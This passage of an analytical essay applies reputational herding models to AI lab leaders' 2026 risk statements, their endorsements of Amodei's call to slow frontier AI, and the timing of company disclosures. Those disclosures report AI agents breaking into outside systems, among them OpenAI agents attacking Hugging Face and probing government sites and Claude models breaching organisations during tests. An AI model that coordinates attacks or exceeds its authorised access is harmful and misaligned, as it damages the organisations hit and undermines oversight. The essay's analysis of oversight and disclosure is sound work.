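The figures also describe different events. Amodei's 2023 range was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and his 2025 figure was for things going "really, really badly". Musk's 20 per cent was for annihilation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction. If Amodei's broad category exceeded extinction by the same factor of four, his 25 per cent would correspond to about 6 per cent for Musk's event. The two leaders could therefore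 disagree by a factor of three while appearing to agree. (Neither has given a deadline with every figure, which makes the comparison rougher still.)

Amodei's latest position makes a single risk estimate harder to interpret. In Part 2 he says that good choices can make the risk very small, and rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if companies are careful and 45 per cent if they aren't, and that the two cases are equally likely. His overall estimate is 25 per cent. If he becomes 80 per cent confident that companies will be careful, it falls to 13 per cent, even though he has learned nothing new about AI itself.

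Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to taking this position at face value. He says that Amodei offers little argument for it, and that he has to hold it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to make it safer. A leader with that strategy would call the risk serious but manageable whatever his rivals said.

Changes in leaders' statements over time support the reputational models better than the wording or the numbers do. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Amodei complained that public opinion had swung the same way, from exaggerated fear in 2023 and 2024 to enthusiasm about opportunities, but he kept warning throughout (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In these models, a speaker who wants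 to look able leans towards what evaluators already believe if they can't score the forecast. Altman's change fits that, but it also fits a sincere change of mind about competition with China, which was the reason he gave.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

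Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported endorsements from Altman and Musk the same day. Hassabis also said that the essay pointed towards the right path, though people still had to work out the details, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

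| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said or did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei | Argues that politics moves too slowly for AI | Small |
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Ask the US government to help develop ways to pace AI | Some: they disagree in public with the race their employers are in |
| July and August | *News* | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; METR publishes its investigation on 26 August | |
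| Early September | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Resigns and accuses the companies of gambling with lives | His job |
| 12 September | Amodei | Calls for slower progress and commits to evaluators | Substantial if Anthropic keeps its word |
| 12 September | Altman | Agrees and pledges the same kind of evaluators | Substantial if OpenAI keeps its word |
| 12 September | Musk | "Dario is right" | None |
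| Within days | Hassabis | Supports the direction, with details open | Almost none |
| 15 September | Zuckerberg | Sees no need for a joint slowdown | Small |
| 29 September | Six companies, including Meta and xAI | Sign a voluntary White House accord | Small |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Names four outside assessors | Some |
| November | Amodei | Proposes laws, including speed limits on AI that improves itself | Some |

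### Whether the summer's events explain the timing

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of AI agents working together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could do enormous damage within six to twelve months. Every other lab leader could also read about the attack, and each could see how much work AI was taking over at his own company.

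Leaders can come to agree without copying each other if they respond to the same event. Suppose several leaders each think there is a 20 per cent chance that models will soon be too dangerous to keep developing at the current pace, and each would call for a slowdown above 40 per cent. If they all saw an event that was three times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not, each leader's estimate would rise to 43 per cent. They would all call for a slowdown in the same month, even if they never spoke to each other.

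The shared news explains why Altman and Musk both spoke that month better than it explains why they spoke on the same day. If each had been equally likely to speak on any of the 36 days from METR's report to the end of September, regardless of what Amodei did, the chance of both picking 12 September would be about 1 in 1,300. Amodei's essay clearly prompted their statements. How well the herding models fit depends on whether the essay also changed what they were willing to say about the danger.

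The record suggests that Altman had no contrary evidence to abandon. He said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. That is his own account, but earlier evidence supports it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. Musk, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, also shows no sign of having had contrary evidence.

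The order in which people spoke also casts doubt on the idea that Amodei led and the others followed. More than a thousand employees spoke before him, among them Jared Kaplan, one of his co-founders. Amodei had already written in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were far too slow for the technology. If anyone was following in September, Amodei may have been following his own staff.

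Altman's later behaviour is harder to explain by a wish to please the most powerful evaluator. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, and that Altman responded by suggesting it could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. A speaker who leaned towards the government's existing opinion would have dropped the subject.

### Rival explanations for the same chorus

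Competition between the companies explains the delay and the sudden agreement without any role for reputation. Suppose a leader values the safety gained from slowing down at 5. Slowing alone would cost him 20 in lost business, but slowing together with his rivals would cost only 2. He would be 15 worse off if he slowed alone and 3 better off if they all did, so he keeps quiet until a rival shows it is willing to slow down and then agrees at once, without having changed his beliefs about AI.

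The employees described this pressure in July. Amodei argued that coordination would give the companies more time without them losing their commercial advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports his warning that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. Public essays and replies may be one of the few ways rivals can safely show each other that they are willing to coordinate.

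In Part 2, Amodei describes another mechanism, competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Companies would match Anthropic for this reason even if everyone were certain of every leader's ability. Mowshowitz cautions that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. Altman replied too quickly to have heard from any recruits, but he could have anticipated what they would say.

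A more cynical reading is that the front-runners simply wanted to freeze their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its head asked everyone to slow down. On this reading, Anthropic and OpenAI should have supported the plan, and the companies trailing them should have opposed it. Zuckerberg's reaction fits that pattern, but Musk's does not, although his three-word reply committed him to nothing and so may not count as evidence against this reading. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

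### What became of Altman's pledge

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. But Altman's reply is the better test because he promised something that others could later check.

OpenAI matched Amodei's words on 12 September without giving anything up. That would change when outsiders asked for access. OpenAI had already let three outside researchers work on site after the Hugging Face attack, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

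In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo's staff will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information from them on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also chooses which employees they may talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

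Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to speak to employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to talk to more people.

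Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's words within hours and delivered part of the substance two months later. If endorsements are cheap talk, we would expect a gap like this. But a sincere company might also fall short at first, because giving outsiders an employee's access to secret systems is difficult. OpenAI's next round of agreements should help distinguish these two explanations, since practical difficulties ought to shrink with experience.

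The terms given to evaluators also matter for Zwiebel's model. If evaluators had the same access at every company, they would create a common standard, and the public could compare the companies' records. OpenAI has so far given each of its four evaluators different terms, which makes comparison difficult even within one company.

### Releasing bad news when others do

Forecasts of catastrophe cannot yet be checked against outcomes, but intrusions by AI models have already happened. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that their models had broken into, or tried to break into, outside systems without permission. The victims were real organisations, so outsiders could confirm what had happened.

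| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed what | Cost | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack | Some: it reveals a breach | The attack on 11 to 13 July |
| After 20 July | OpenAI, having found that its own agents were probably responsible | High | The victim's report |
| 30 July | Anthropic: three organisations breached, in tests going back to April | High, but lower than for a first disclosure | OpenAI's admission |
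| 9 September | Anthropic: a fourth incident | Some | METR's investigation of OpenAI |
| 15 September | Zuckerberg: Meta delayed a model over safety and security, with no mention of an intrusion | Small | Amodei's essay |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: its agents had probed US government sites | High | More than two months of similar news |

The July dates for OpenAI come from its own technical report on the incident. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* covers Anthropic's first disclosure, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* covers the fourth incident. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, but besides OpenAI he named only Anthropic. A full comparison would need the dates when Google and Meta found and disclosed any intrusions by their models.

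*Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) presents a model in which people hold back bad news until others have some too. Each manager pays to keep a project going that may never succeed. The manager knows how good the project would be if it succeeded, but outsiders don't. Better managers have better projects and hold on to them longer, so outsiders take giving up as a sign of low ability. Managers therefore give up later than they should.

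Then a public shock forces some managers to stop, regardless of their ability. Everyone can see the shock, but only the manager knows whether it hit his own project. A manager whose project survived can now give up and let people assume the shock forced him to stop.

Suppose 100 projects are running, ranked by quality from 0 to 100, and a shock ends one of them at random. On average that project ranks 50. If the managers of the nine worst projects also quit, the ten that end together have an average rank of (9 × 4.5 + 50)/10, or about 9. Outsiders can't tell the ten apart, so they rate each as a 9. Managers whose projects rank below 9 look better by quitting, but those above 9 would look worse, so no one else quits. A shock to 1 per cent of projects therefore ends 10 per cent of them, the same figure Grenadier and colleagues report. If quality is evenly spread and nobody gains by waiting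 for the project to pay off, the share that ends is the square root of the share hit by the shock, so a shock to 5 per cent ends about 22 per cent.

Weak managers delay abandoning their projects in the hope that a shock will give them cover, and able managers then have to hold on even longer to look different from them. In the paper's example with a 1 per cent shock, this adds about 40 per cent to the life of the worst projects and 20 per cent to that of the best. Hopeless projects therefore accumulate during a long quiet period, and managers will abandon them at the next opportunity.

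### Applying it to the intrusions

In this analogy, a company that has kept an intrusion secret is the manager with a failing project, and OpenAI's admission is the shock. The shock must hit some able people for the model to apply, and OpenAI meets this condition because most observers regard it as one of the most capable labs.

OpenAI's admission might have made other laboratories more willing to disclose their own intrusions. Suppose half of laboratories are careful, and evaluators think a careful one has a 20 per cent chance of an intrusion in a given year and a careless one 60 per cent. A lone disclosure then lowers their estimate of the chance that the company is careful from 50 to 25 per cent. If OpenAI's case persuades them that common testing methods expose even careful laboratories to a 40 per cent risk, the same disclosure lowers the estimate only to 40 per cent. The smaller drop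 is a sharing-the-blame effect, in a case where everyone can see the outcome.

Amodei encouraged this reading when he warned against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. He had an interest in that view because his own company had incidents too. But he also called the other incidents less severe, so he was not suggesting that the companies were equally to blame.

The analogy is weak in two ways. A company carries on after disclosing an intrusion, whereas abandoning a project ends it, and a company that never had an intrusion has nothing to disclose. Grenadier and colleagues mention a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that is closer to this case. In it, companies reveal information truthfully but choose when, and bad news about the market, unlike good news, prompts them to reveal it immediately.

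Two ordinary explanations also predict a cluster of disclosures after OpenAI's.

| Explanation | When the company learns of its own incident | What sets the date of disclosure | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending in | Before the rival's news | The rival's news, which makes the incident look less unusual | Companies hold back nothing they already know |
| Audit | After the rival's news, by searching old records | The end of the search | More disclosures as searches continue |
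| Exposure | Before or after | A victim or reporter who is about to publish | Silence about incidents that outsiders can't detect |

The risk of exposure best explains OpenAI's disclosure, because the victim had reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. That risk may also have affected Anthropic. If each of three breached organisations had a 20 per cent chance of going public in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so is 49 per cent. If news about OpenAI led all three to search their records and doubled each one's chance to 40 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 78 per cent. A company facing those odds would rather publish first, regardless of how its rivals' disclosures had affected the penalty. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to tell investors about known problems.

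The age of Anthropic's incidents doesn't show whether the company was waiting until it could share the blame. Some of the tests dated from April, but a company might disclose old incidents either because it had been waiting or because an audit had just uncovered them. The timing of the fourth incident's disclosure is more useful evidence. A leader who wanted to share the blame should have disclosed every incident he knew about in July, when the blame was easiest to share. If Anthropic's staff knew about the fourth incident by then, waiting until September to disclose it counts against this motive. If they found it later, the September disclosure is consistent with an audit.

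Choosing between the explanations therefore depends on knowing which day someone at each company first recognised an intrusion. Embedded evaluators could establish this if they had access to internal records, since reporting incidents is part of the role Amodei proposed for them. Until the companies give verifiable dates for their discoveries, an audit or fear of exposure explains the sequence with fewer assumptions than blending in does.

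Grenadier and colleagues suggest separating a real shock from strategic imitation statistically, by comparing people who care a lot about their reputation with people who hardly care. The second group has little reason to blend in, so its exits measure the real shock, and any extra exits in the first group are imitation. In their example, raising the importance of reputation from 0.1 to 0.6 increases voluntary exits from 5.8 to 15 per cent of projects, while forced exits barely change. They cite a study of layoffs that used short tenure as a sign of strong reputational concern and found that chief executives with four years or less in the job were more likely to cut staff in a recession. Among the lab leaders, only Musk at xAI has been in the job for four years or less.

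### High and low standing

Graham expects people of high standing to copy more, other things being equal, and Yan expects them to copy less. The September sequence looks like a chance to compare these predictions, with Amodei as the leader and Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg as possible followers.

Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 and probably has the highest scientific standing of the four. He followed, as Graham would predict, but with reservations, which is closer to Yan. Zuckerberg, who has never had much of a reputation as a judge of AI's dangers, declined to follow. His refusal fits Graham, because Zuckerberg had little reputation to protect, but it fits equally well with his complete control of his company and the scepticism he had expressed nine years earlier. Musk and Altman are hard to rank, because investors might put Musk at the top while safety researchers might put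 both men near the bottom.

Both predictions also require comparing people of equal ability. Until the outcomes of these four men's catastrophe forecasts are known, nobody can separate a difference in standing from a difference in judgement.

Even a perfect ranking by standing would not help much. If three of four people follow and one does not, the dissenter will have the lowest standing a quarter of the time by chance. If two follow and two don't, the followers will be the two with the highest standing one time in six by chance. Researchers conventionally want that probability to be one in twenty or less, which requires at least three people on each side and a flawless split. For a good chance of detecting a more realistic difference, say 60 per cent of one group following and 40 per cent of the other, they would need nearly 100 people in each group.

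Collecting more statements from the same leaders adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten comments by Musk all come from a man with the same temperament, the same companies and the same control over them, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. Comments by different leaders in the same week respond to the same news, so they aren't independent either.

The employees' July statement is more promising because its 1,171 signatories vary widely in seniority. If its organisers recorded when each person signed and which names were already visible, researchers could test whether well-known scientists followed their colleagues more or less readily than junior ones did. They would also need to know who saw the statement and decided not to sign.
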